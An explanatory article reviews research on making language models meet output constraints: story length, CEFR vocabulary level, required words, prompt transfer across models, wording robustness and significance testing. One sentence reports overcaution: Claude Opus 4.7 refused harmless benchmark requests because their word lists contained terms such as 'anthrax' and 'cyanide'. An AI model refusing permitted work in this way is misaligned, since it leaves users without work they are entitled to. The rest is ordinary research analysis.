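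Models from 2026 do better, but their errors still depend on the requested length. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) asked for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words, with 30 prompts in each of six length ranges. The table shows the average ratio of written to requested words, where 1.00 means the two are equal.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 words | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
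|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

GPT-5.4 wrote about 50% more than requested for the shortest stories, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote little more than half the requested length for the longest. These are averages, so a ratio near 1 could come from a mix of stories that are much too long and much too short. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models had an output limit of 16,384 tokens. A 12,000-word story comes close to that limit, particularly if reasoning counts towards it, so some of the shortfall in the last column may be due to the limit.

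Reaching the requested length doesn't guarantee a good story. GPT-5.4's quality score, from a judge that was not given the requested length, fell from 76.9 for stories of up to 4,000 words to 59.5 for the longest group, while stories by human writers scored 68.1 and 71.4. Gemma 4 31B's score fell less, but its "long" stories were only about a third of the requested length, and short texts are easier to keep consistent.

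Results from different length benchmarks are hard to combine. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens and fell short beyond that. LIFEBench, whose results sound worse, uses different tasks and units. *LARFT* (2026) uses LIFEBench without the targets above 4,000 words, which are the hardest for models, and *Length Value Model* (2026) measures length on LIFEBench's tasks in tokens instead of words. Scores from either paper can't be compared with the original LIFEBench ranking.

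For an 8,000-word text, it may be better to request ten sections of 800 words and have a program count the words in each. Models rarely stop far too early when asked for 800 words, and a section of the wrong length would be easy to revise without changing the others.

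## Vocabulary level and required words

Besides meeting the length requirement, the teacher's story must suit readers at level A2 and contain the words "bridge" and "lantern". A prompt can constrain vocabulary in three ways. It can name a level and leave the choice of words to the model. It can list the permitted words, so that any other word breaks the constraint. Or it can list words that must appear, without limiting the rest of the text. "Use this word list" could mean either permitted or required words, so the prompt should specify which.

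A program can check both kinds of list, but a vocabulary level is harder to check because the usual measures of difficulty can give different results for the same text.

### How to measure difficulty

A graded word list gives each word a level, but grading a whole text requires a rule for combining those levels. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) uses the highest level of any word, so one B2 word such as "abandon" puts a paragraph at B2. Three models wrote 492 descriptions of programming problems, and only one was graded below B2 under this rule. The rule is stricter for longer texts. If each word has an independent 1% chance of being above A2, about 63% of 100-word stories will contain such a word (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634).

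*Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), a study of Japanese tutoring, instead measures the share of words above the target level. If a list puts "lantern" at B1 and every other word in the teacher's story at A2 or below, the story is B1 under the first rule, but only 1% of its words are too hard under the second. Some words also have several levels. For example, "bridge" is easier as a noun than in "bridge the gap". *CEFR-Annotated WordNet* (2025) therefore takes a level straight from its list only when the list gives the word a single level.

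Readability formulas ignore which words a text uses. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) measured Spanish texts with three of them. Two count syllables per word and words per sentence, and the third counts letters instead of syllables. A formula that counts syllables rates "abandon" and "banana" as equally difficult. A story in short sentences full of short, rare words would score as easy on a formula but as hard on a word list. These formulas are also questionable for very short texts, because researchers developed the English originals for longer ones.

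Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on six features, three of which are readability formulas. It identified the right level for only 66% of texts.

Asking a language model for the level is even less reliable. *Ace-CEFR* (2025) measured a model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its ratings and the correct ones, with each level counting as 1. Without examples the error was 1.45, a typical miss of 1.2 levels, compared with 2.37 for always guessing the middle rating. The error fell to 0.98 with 64 graded examples in the prompt, and to 0.78 when the researchers averaged three runs with different examples. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether a story is at A2 should therefore include some graded texts for comparison and still treat the answer as an estimate.

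### Naming and describing a level

The idea that a fuller description of the level helps goes back to *From Tarzan to Tolkien* by Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024). Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan report that GPT-4 made fewer errors in that study when writing stories at a given level if the prompt gave more detail about the CEFR. Smaller models, with 7 billion parameters, also improved in the 2024 study, but similar models did not in a 2025 study by Benedetto and colleagues. Alfter (2024) got better vocabulary lists by asking for levels from 0 to 4 than by naming CEFR levels, though those prompts didn't describe the levels.

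Small models may hardly respond to a named level. Gendron and colleagues tested seven open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that defined the requested level. The replies were at the right level 14% to 19% of the time and missed by 1.65 to 2.42 levels on average. Picking one of the six levels at random would be right 17% of the time and miss by about 1.9 levels on average. Further training on labelled sentences raised the share of replies at the right level to between 19% and 26%.

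These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. If the classifier is right only 66% of the time, even a model that always wrote at the requested level would score about 66%. The team also trained the classifier on news texts, so it may be less accurate on short conversational replies. One published failure is clear without a classifier. When asked for an A1-level explanation of machine learning, a model answered that it is "a subset of artificial intelligence that involves the use of algorithms". Machine learning is usually explained with difficult words, and the model used them even though the prompt specified a level.

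### Grammar guidance and required words in Arabic

A prompt can also describe the features of a level. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe, 2026) compared five prompts for Arabic essays. The first named only the topic, and the second added the level. The third gave guidance on grammar and style, such as how deeply to nest the parts of a sentence and which connecting words suit the level. The fourth named the level and listed words to include, and the fifth combined this list with the grammar guidance.

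To score the results, they built a reference profile for each level from 3,428 graded essays. A profile is the average of more than 40 features, such as sentence length and the number of nouns. They averaged the same features over all of GPT-4o's essays for that level and compared the two sets of numbers using cosine similarity:

cos(P, Q) = Σ PᵢQᵢ / (√(Σ Pᵢ²) × √(Σ Qᵢ²))

Here Pᵢ is feature i in the reference profile and Qᵢ is the same feature in GPT-4o's essays. Both are first rescaled so that 0 is the average and negative values are below it. A similarity of 1 means the essays depart from the average in the same direction and proportions as the reference, and −1 means they depart in exactly the opposite way.

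| Prompt | Whole profile | Parts of speech only | Readability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Level | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Level and grammar guidance | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Level and required words | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Level, grammar guidance and required words | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The abstract attributes the score of 0.91 to prompts with word lists, but the tables and the conclusion attribute it to grammar guidance. Adding required words lowered the similarity to the profile. Rabih and colleagues suggest that the model built its sentences around the words it had to include, which disturbed the grammar. Another possible cause is that the two prompts with required words asked for an engaging narrative, while the prompt that only named the level asked for an essay. A story may well use more verbs and fewer adjectives than an essay at the same level.

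The last column uses a separate model that rates the reading difficulty of Arabic sentences on a 19-point scale. By this measure, adding required words improved the result from 0.83, when the prompt only named the level, to 0.93. Whether required words helped or hurt therefore depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. Grammar guidance did best on both measures.

Its lead on the profile is partly circular, because the targets in the guidance came from the same profiles that the researchers used for scoring. The prompt specified how deep GPT-4o's sentence structures should be, and output with that depth scored higher. The readability rating is better evidence, since it comes from a model that doesn't use the profiles directly.

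The word lists also can't show the effect of limiting an essay to permitted words, because each essay had to include the listed words but could use any others. GPT-4o suggested words for each topic, and those at the wrong level were removed using a graded dictionary. For a beginner's essay about a favourite day, the required words included "morning", "food" and "friend".

For A2, the level the teacher needs, naming the level gave a similarity of 0.36, and grammar guidance raised it to 0.90. At B1, the similarity was negative both with the level alone (−0.22) and with grammar guidance (−0.23). Rabih and colleagues explain that GPT-4o overestimated how complex B1 texts should be and wrote closer to B2. The model also seems to write complex Arabic by default, which may have contributed. With no level in the prompt, its essays had a similarity of 0.97 to the advanced profiles on advanced topics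 and −0.77 to the beginner profiles on beginner topics.

The negative scores probably exaggerate this drift. B1 is close to the average of the six levels, so a small change can turn a slightly negative value positive. The reference essays have 180 words at B1 and 233 at B2, and the average across the six levels is about 193. Essays of 200 words would be closer to B1 than to B2, but they would be above the average while B1 is below it, which lowers the similarity.

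The study tested only GPT-4o and generated one essay per topic and prompt. Because it compared averages, a similarity of 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of essays were at the right level. The reference essays are also a poor model of reading material, because all but 208 are synthetic and the profiles describe how learners write, not what they can read. The results still give the teacher a reason to describe A2 grammar in the prompt, for example by asking for short sentences with few subordinate clauses.

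### Levels that drift during a conversation

A language tutor has to keep to the student's level over many replies. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan had four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play both a Spanish tutor and the student. The tutor's system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, named level A1, B1 or C1 and described what learners at that level can do. Each model produced 30 nine-turn conversations at each level, for a total of 360 across the four models.

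The prompt did affect how hard the tutor's messages were to read. On a formula where higher scores mean easier text, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points lower than A1 messages, and C1 messages scored 12 to 17 points lower than A1. But as the conversations went on, the messages generally became longer and harder to read at every level, and the differences between the levels shrank. Even the C1 messages averaged about 70 or more, which is easy enough for schoolchildren, so they were probably never advanced.

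Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift and describe it as a return to the models' unconstrained behaviour. But they didn't run any conversations without a level, so it's unclear whether the messages were approaching that behaviour. The simulated student could also have caused the drift, because its prompt didn't mention a level. A supposed beginner could write fluent Spanish, and the tutor could adapt to it. The researchers don't expect human students to change the result much, because models have also drifted from system prompts in conversations with real users. Giving the tutor the same prewritten student messages at every level would show whether the simulated student caused the drift.

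In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to control each reply by rewriting the conversation history before passing it to the model. The name comes from fiction, where a "retcon" revises earlier events in a series.

1. A classifier estimates the CEFR level of the earlier messages.
2. The software inserts an instruction before each graded message, asking for the level that the message turned out to have.
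3. After the last message, it adds an instruction with the level the next reply should have.
4. The model reads the whole record and writes the reply.

The earlier messages now look like correct responses to level instructions, so each one serves as an example. In ordinary few-shot prompting, only the final reply in each sample conversation serves as an example.

Kogan and colleagues wrote 20 English conversations of 20 turns each, used half as examples and half for testing, and requested replies at all six levels. The table shows the error for a Gemini model, using the best number of sample conversations for each few-shot method. The last column is the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss in levels.

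| Prompt | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Level instruction, no examples | 1.62 | 1.3 levels |
| Retcon, no sample conversations | 0.82 | 0.9 levels |
| Few-shot, 8 sample conversations | 0.66 | 0.8 levels |
| Retcon, 4 sample conversations | 0.54 | 0.7 levels |

Even without sample conversations, Retcon halved the error by turning the current conversation into examples. The plain prompt already had the level instruction right before the reply, so repeating the level at the end of a conversation isn't enough by itself. The number of examples can't explain the whole advantage either, because few-shot prompting with 100 examples had an error of 0.70, while Retcon had 0.56 with a similar number. Kogan and colleagues suggest that having the examples closer together and nearer the final instruction also helps, but they did not test these effects separately.

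The same classifier labelled the examples and scored the replies, so the model may partly have learned the classifier's criteria for each level. An expert estimated the classifier's mean squared error at under 0.4, not much lower than Retcon's best result. The test also differs from the problem Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan describe. The earlier messages were fixed and had mixed levels, so the experiment measures how well a model switches to a requested level, but not whether it can hold one as a conversation develops.

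Retcon needs a classifier that runs during the conversation, which a teacher is unlikely to have. A teacher who requests a series of stories could do something similar by hand, putting each earlier story in the prompt labeled with its actual level. If a story requested at A2 turned out to be B1, the teacher would label it B1 so that the model would not take it as an example of A2.

### Stories limited to known words

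Language learners often review vocabulary with flashcard programs that show each word again shortly before they are likely to forget it. Kamzela, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *SRS-Stories*, wanted to replace the cards with stories of 500 to 750 words. A story may use only words the learner already knows plus ten new ones, and each new word should appear at least three times. The researchers chose the ten words at random from the next level up, so the words rarely had a topic in common.

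In the simplest version, Llama 3.1 70B received the ten words and a request for a story, without the list of known words. A program then searched the story for unknown words and prompted the model to replace them with simpler ones, up to five times. In another version, the model first suggested titles, picked one and wrote an outline.

Kamzela and colleagues compared these prompts with constrained beam search, which keeps several partial texts in progress during generation, steers them towards the required words and sets the probability of forbidden words to zero. The table shows averages over 200 stories for learners at level B1. A language model rated grammar and coherence from 1 to 5.

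| | Constrained beam search | Prompt and rewriting | Outline, prompt and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words that appear at least once | 94.9% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Average uses of each new word | 1.46 | 1.92 | 2.68 |
| Unknown words in the text | 6.71% | 0.64% | 0.52% |
| Grammar | 3.22 | 4.05 | 3.98 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 4.22 | 4.17 |

The paper's main table gives 0.01% unknown words for the version with an outline, but its detailed results give 0.52%. The main table seems to show the proportion, 0.0052 rounded to 0.01, as a percentage.

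All three methods included about 95% of the new words, but prompting left far fewer unknown words and produced better grammar. Beam search's poor result on unknown words is a little surprising, since it was supposed to block them. Perhaps its list of forbidden words was incomplete. The comparison also favours prompting, because only the prompted stories went through a checker and five rounds of rewriting.

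Neither method fully met the constraints. If each new word appears 95.4% of the time, independently of the others, about 62% of stories contain all ten (0.954¹⁰ ≈ 0.624). At an unknown-word rate of 0.64%, a 578-word story has about four unknown words. The prompts asked for at least three uses, but every English version with Llama averaged fewer.

People fluent in English as a second language rated 50 English stories written with each of two methods and found a smaller difference in quality than the judge did.

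| Human rating, 1 to 5 | Constrained beam search | Prompt and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the new words | 1.24 | 3.88 |
| Grammar | 3.56 | 4.08 |
| Coherence | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| Interest | 3.23 | 2.94 |
| Overall | 3.24 | 3.08 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Beam search included the words but sometimes just listed them out of context. A keyword checker would pass such a story, but it wouldn't help someone trying to learn what the words mean. The paper bases its claim that prompted stories are more coherent on the language model's ratings, and the human ratings don't support it.

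Rewriting creates a second conflict, between fluency and keeping the new words. Kamzela and colleagues tried marking the unknown words in the text instead of listing them for the model. At level B1, this raised the judge's coherence rating from 4.22 to 4.30, but the share of new words that appeared fell from 95.4% to 81.1%, and unknown words rose from 0.64% to 3.86%. At C1, only 36% of the new words remained, even though the rewriting prompt told the model not to remove them. The pattern was reversed in Chinese, where marking the unknown words kept 78% of the new words and the basic method kept only 19%.

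One of the published stories shows how this can happen. It was supposed to teach ten words, including "reluctant", "imagine", "tuition" and "unexpectedly", but none of these four appears. The heroine's friends are "uncertain to support her idea", an unidiomatic phrase that looks like a failed replacement for "reluctant". Another of the ten words, "carriage", appears more than 20 times, which would hide the missing words in an average. The teacher could run into the same problem, since a model told to simplify a story for A2 might change "lantern" to "lamp". A program should therefore recheck the required words and the length after every revision.

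Other models did worse than Llama. With the same prompt and rewriting method, Llama included 95% of the new words on average across three levels, compared with 78% for a DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion parameters, 75% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 34% for Aya 23 35B. Each of the other three also left at least seven times as many unknown words as Llama. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

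Some methods also reduce difficult words without rewriting. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* describes generating five replies and choosing the one with the lowest estimated share of words above the learner's level, or the shorter reply if there is a tie. This needs only a graded word list and works with any model. Another method in the study adjusts the probability of each next word, using a small classifier that predicts whether the finished text will be easy enough. That requires access to the model's probabilities, so most users of commercial chatbots can't apply it.

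### When the list of required words grows

Including one or two given words is among the easiest constraints for models to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, compared with 62% and 81% for two kinds of character-count constraint.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tests how many required words models can include in a single response. In its benchmark, IFScale, models must write a business report that contains between 10 and 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 got worse at a steady rate, and weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped quickly and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

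With long lists, models mostly left words out instead of using another form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With a 500-word list, Llama 4 Scout omitted words about 35 times as often as it changed their form. The checker counted both as failures, while the *SRS-Stories* checker accepted other forms, so the two studies' inclusion rates aren't comparable. Words late in the list were more likely to be missing, especially in lists of 150 to 200 words, so putting the most important words first may help at that length. Position made less difference in lists of more than 300 words.

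A language model judged that the reports mostly remained coherent, except those by o3 and o4-mini. When given 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so including them all would have made roughly every third word a keyword. A 100-word story could have a similar problem if the teacher required 20 or 30 specific words.

By May 2026, models could handle much longer lists of required words. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran IFScale for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on lists of 5,000, though its score dipped at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on lists of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half on lists of 2,000.

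Claude Opus 4.7 refused requests whose lists happened to contain combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning and returned almost no report. These failures had little to do with keeping track of words. A report that scores 99% is still missing 50 of 5,000 words, so a checker that requires every word would fail it.

A model's performance on long keyword lists is a poor guide to how many different constraints it can handle, because keywords rarely interfere with each other and the model can satisfy each one in a single place. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing words wherever they occurred in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing.

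Mixed constraints are harder still. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. With eight constraints, a model that met about 41% of the individual constraints met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have met all eight only 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸), so failures tended to occur together, as in Xu and colleagues' tests. Planning before writing did not raise the number of constraints that models could handle, and self-correction or choosing the best of five attempts raised it by only one or two. For the teacher, requiring two words adds little difficulty by itself, but it is harder to get a story that includes both words, has exactly 100 words and stays at A2.

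## Testing a prompting claim across models

A teacher who reads that few-shot examples raise compliance by 10 points will probably be using a different model from the one studied, and a newer one a year later. Few studies test whether such an effect holds in other models. Those that do mostly find that the effect changes, though some of the changes are small enough to be noise.

### How well results carry over

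*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on programming problems. It tested a plain request, two examples, a step-by-step instruction, a prompt with both correct and deliberately wrong explanations, and an instruction to write the reasoning as code. The table shows how many more or fewer of 195 problems each model solved than with the plain request, averaged over three runs.

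| Model | Two examples | Step by step | Correct and wrong explanations | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Examples helped GPT-4o much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer GPT models have already learned much of what prompting techniques like this used to provide. Examples and contrasting explanations each lowered Qwen2's score and raised Qwen2.5's, so only the newer model benefited, although Rudyk and colleagues write that Qwen models "continue to benefit" from both. The step-by-step prompt helped the older Mistral model and hurt Mistral Large, but size could be the reason, since the older model has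 7 billion parameters and Mistral Large has about 123 billion.

Many of these differences are also no larger than the noise. With the same plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69 problems in one run and 75 in another, and the paper reports no significance tests. An earlier study had tested GPT-4o with the same kinds of prompt on the same problems. Examples raised the share of problems it solved from 47.7% to 51.6% in that study, but only from 42.3% to 43.6% in the new one. These two estimates of the benefit for GPT-4o differ by 2.6 points, nearly as much as the 3.1 points that separate GPT-3.5 Turbo from GPT-4o in the new study.

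The evidence on compliance is indirect because the tests measured whether the code worked. The prompts contained one output constraint, to reply with a function in a single code block. But the team dropped 23 of its 218 problems because at least one reply had no usable code, and usually no code at all. The results therefore leave out the failures most relevant to compliance.

Prompts tuned for one model also seem to transfer poorly to others. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) wrote a system prompt for each of 11 models using an optimizer, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. They then tested every model with the prompts written for the others. The task was to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Prompts tuned for another model mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy,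 which fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or about six of the 400 test questions. One model's prompt could also help a second model even when the second model's prompt didn't help the first.

Optimized prompts sometimes transfer between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts optimized for other models. Perhaps those prompts contained general chess advice that any model could use, whereas a prompt that corrects one model's habits does little for a model with different habits.

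*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closest to the teacher's problem because it measured compliance with constraints. It shortened few-shot prompts as far as possible for one model, then ran each one ten times on all six models in the study. One prompt shortened for Qwen2.5-32B failed on all five other models. Such heavily shortened prompts are bound to be fragile, and two complete sample stories should transfer better, though one model may still need a detail that another can do without.

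### Wording and scoring in small models

Even for a single model, a result can depend on the wording of the prompt and on which program scores the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open models five versions of each question. One paraphrased it, one reordered the instructions, one added three examples, one reframed the task, and one changed the answer format, which on reasoning questions meant asking for step-by-step reasoning.

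In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst of the first four versions was 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 8 for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral-7B. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Across five tests with ten models, the correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was significant. All ten models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

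DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a suspiciously large gap of 91.6 points on the film reviews, so its worst score was at most 8.4%. Guessing would give about 50%. A model that scores so far below chance has probably answered in a form that the scoring program could not parse.

In the step-by-step version, this made reasoning appear to hurt accuracy badly when it did not. On multiple-choice science questions, the program checked only the first character of each reply, so a model that started with "Let" or "First" got no credit even if it went on to choose the right letter. The average score of five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. When Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the same reasoning, added the words "Final answer:" and had each model choose a letter, the average rose to 80.8%.

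### Ten versions of the same request

Benchmarks normally test each request in only one wording. Dong and colleagues began with a small experiment to see how much variation this misses. They took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and replaced the number with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, phrasing each limit as "at least", "at most" and "around". This gave 10,944 prompts, which they tested on Qwen3-8B.

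Success rates jumped between neighbouring numbers. For example, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail. The new limit is no harder to meet, because any text of up to 600 words also satisfies it, so the change must have led the model to write a different text that was too long. Results were least stable for "around". The larger Qwen3-32B had the same problem.

They then built IFEval++, which adds nine related versions to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three versions reword the prompt and three add a harmless extra requirement, which the checker ignores. The other three change the constraint or the task slightly, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. The score, called *reliable@k*, gives credit only if the model succeeds on all *k* versions:

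reliable@k = 1 if passed(y₁) + passed(y₂) + … + passed(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

Here yⱼ is the reply to version j, and passed(yⱼ) is 1 if that reply meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the 541 cases. When k is 1, only the original prompt counts, so the score is ordinary prompt-level accuracy.

| Model | Original prompt | With three rewordings | With three extra requirements | With three changed constraints or tasks | All ten versions |
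|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 had the smallest drop of the 46 models and Qwen3-0.6B the largest. Dong and colleagues report drops of 18.3% and 61.8% relative to the models' original scores; these equal 17.5 and 35.8 percentage points. Rewording alone lowered scores less than adding a requirement or changing a constraint.

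The 18.3% drop compares passing one version of a prompt with passing all ten, so it doesn't show how much less often GPT-5 complies when someone rewords a prompt. Passing all ten is harder even if every version is equally difficult. A model that passes each version 95% of the time, independently of the others, passes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 66% (0.959¹⁰), well below the 78.4% it achieved. As with several constraints in one prompt, failures tend to occur together because some requests are hard in every version.

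Part of the drop also appears without any change in wording. Dong and colleagues ran the original prompts ten times each on four models, with random sampling, and counted a prompt only if all ten replies passed. Qwen3-8B fell from 87.6% to 71.0% in this test, compared with 58.8% on the ten versions. Repeating the prompt therefore produced 17 points of the 29-point drop for Qwen3-8B, and 6.5 of 21 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison is rough, because the models answered the ten versions without random sampling. But it suggests that a model close to failing will fail after almost any disturbance, including a new wording.

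The size of the drop depends strongly on the constraint. The table gives averages for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

| Constraint | Accuracy | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| A title | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Required words | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| Forbidden words | 94.3% | 69.8% |
| Number of words | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| All capitals | 79.7% | 38.7% |

So if the teacher rewords the prompt, a model should keep including "bridge" and "lantern" much more reliably than it keeps to the word count. Models also differ most clearly on the word count. GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. IFEval's word counts allow a range, so compliance with an exact length would presumably be even less stable.

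Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions, so testing a single wording can put models in the wrong order, and it could do the same to prompting techniques. Dong and colleagues also tried several system prompts, including three personas. Some personas lowered the ten-version score by up to 8.2%, and one that clearly hurt Qwen3-8B had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions closely brought no improvement.

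### Deciding whether a difference is due to chance

Suppose a technique changes compliance on IFEval from 75% to 74%. Whether this could be chance depends on how many individual results changed, because a net loss of seven prompts can come from only seven changes or from about seventy that mostly cancel out.

McNemar's test uses this information. It applies when the same prompts run under two conditions, such as thinking off and thinking on. Prompts that pass both times or fail both times can't show which condition is better, so the test ignores them. Let *b* be the number of prompts that pass only with thinking off, and *c* the number that pass only with thinking on. If thinking made no difference, each changed prompt would be equally likely to fall into either group, like a coin toss. Jadhav and colleagues, who used the test on programming problems, give the formula:

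χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Researchers usually call a result significant when χ² exceeds 3.84, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance alone. In Senthil Kumar's study of thinking mode, thinking fixed about 28 of the 541 prompts for Qwen3-8B and broke about 35, so χ² is (35 − 28)² / (35 + 28) = 49 / 63, or about 0.78, far below the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for all five Qwen3 models, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

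| Model | Fixed by thinking | Broken by thinking | χ² | Chance of a gap at least this large if thinking has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45 | 64 | 3.31 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 43 | 2.32 | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 35 | 0.78 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 29 | 0.16 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 37 | 2.32 | 13% |

None of the five losses is significant at the 5% level, not even the 3.5 points that Qwen3-1.7B lost. But if just one more of its prompts had been broken instead of fixed, making 44 fixed and 65 broken, χ² would have been 4.05 instead of 3.31, and the loss would have been significant. Since the 5% level is a convention, 3.31 is better read as weak evidence of harm than as evidence that there was none.

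The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few results change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes an exact version that calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, using a binomial distribution for *b* with *b* + *c* tosses and a probability of one half. For Qwen3-1.7B, the exact version gives about 8% instead of 7%.

A result that isn't significant also doesn't show that a technique has no effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes this point about its own tests on 400 items, which could easily have missed small effects. IFEval could easily miss them too. If thinking really lowers Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and changes about 12% of results, a study would need roughly 5,500 prompts, ten times as many as IFEval has, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

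Running both conditions on the same prompts allows a paired test, which can require fewer prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated how many items 40 comparisons between models would need. For the median comparison, a formula for separate samples required 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. MulDimIF's comparison of examples with lists couldn't use a paired test because each format had its own 400 tasks.

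### What agreement between models adds

All five Qwen3 models did worse with thinking on, which looks more convincing than any of the individual results. If thinking had no effect and the five results were independent, all five would move in the same direction about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The table totals 154 prompts fixed and 208 broken, which raises χ² to 8.1, well past the threshold.

But the five results aren't independent. Every model answered the same 541 prompts, and models from one family have similar training, so they may well fail on the same prompts. If all five always changed on the same prompts and in the same direction, the extra models would add no information, and χ² would be about 1.6. The correct value is between 1.6 and 8.1. One could narrow it down by repeatedly drawing 541 prompts at random from the set, with replacement, and keeping all five models' results for each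 prompt together. The spread of the average loss over these draws would show how much it depends on the choice of prompts.

Even a clear result from this analysis would apply only to Qwen3 models, since thinking mostly helped the Hunyuan models. If a result holds across several sizes of one family, it is less likely to be an accident of one model, but only tests on other families can show whether the effect is general. Similarly, a result that holds for ten models on IFEval may not hold on other prompts, since many of those models are probably overfitted to IFEval.

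### An experiment on the story request

None of the studies so far tests the teacher's whole request under each of the main techniques. The following design would do so.

| Part of the design | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prompts | plain; with two examples; with a role; with a step-by-step instruction |
| Constraints | length only; level only; two required words only; all of them |
| Models | an older and a newer model of similar size from each of two families |
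| Topics | 200, each with two suitable words |
| Wordings | five, each used for 40 topics |
| Samples | three stories for each combination |

This comes to 38,400 stories (4 × 4 × 4 × 200 × 3), of which 9,600 have all the constraints. The scale is realistic, since Jadhav and colleagues evaluated 22,140 programs to test combinations of three kinds of instruction. A smaller version could use only the full request, but it wouldn't show whether a technique makes models worse at meeting the word count when that is the only constraint, or only when they must also meet the level requirement.

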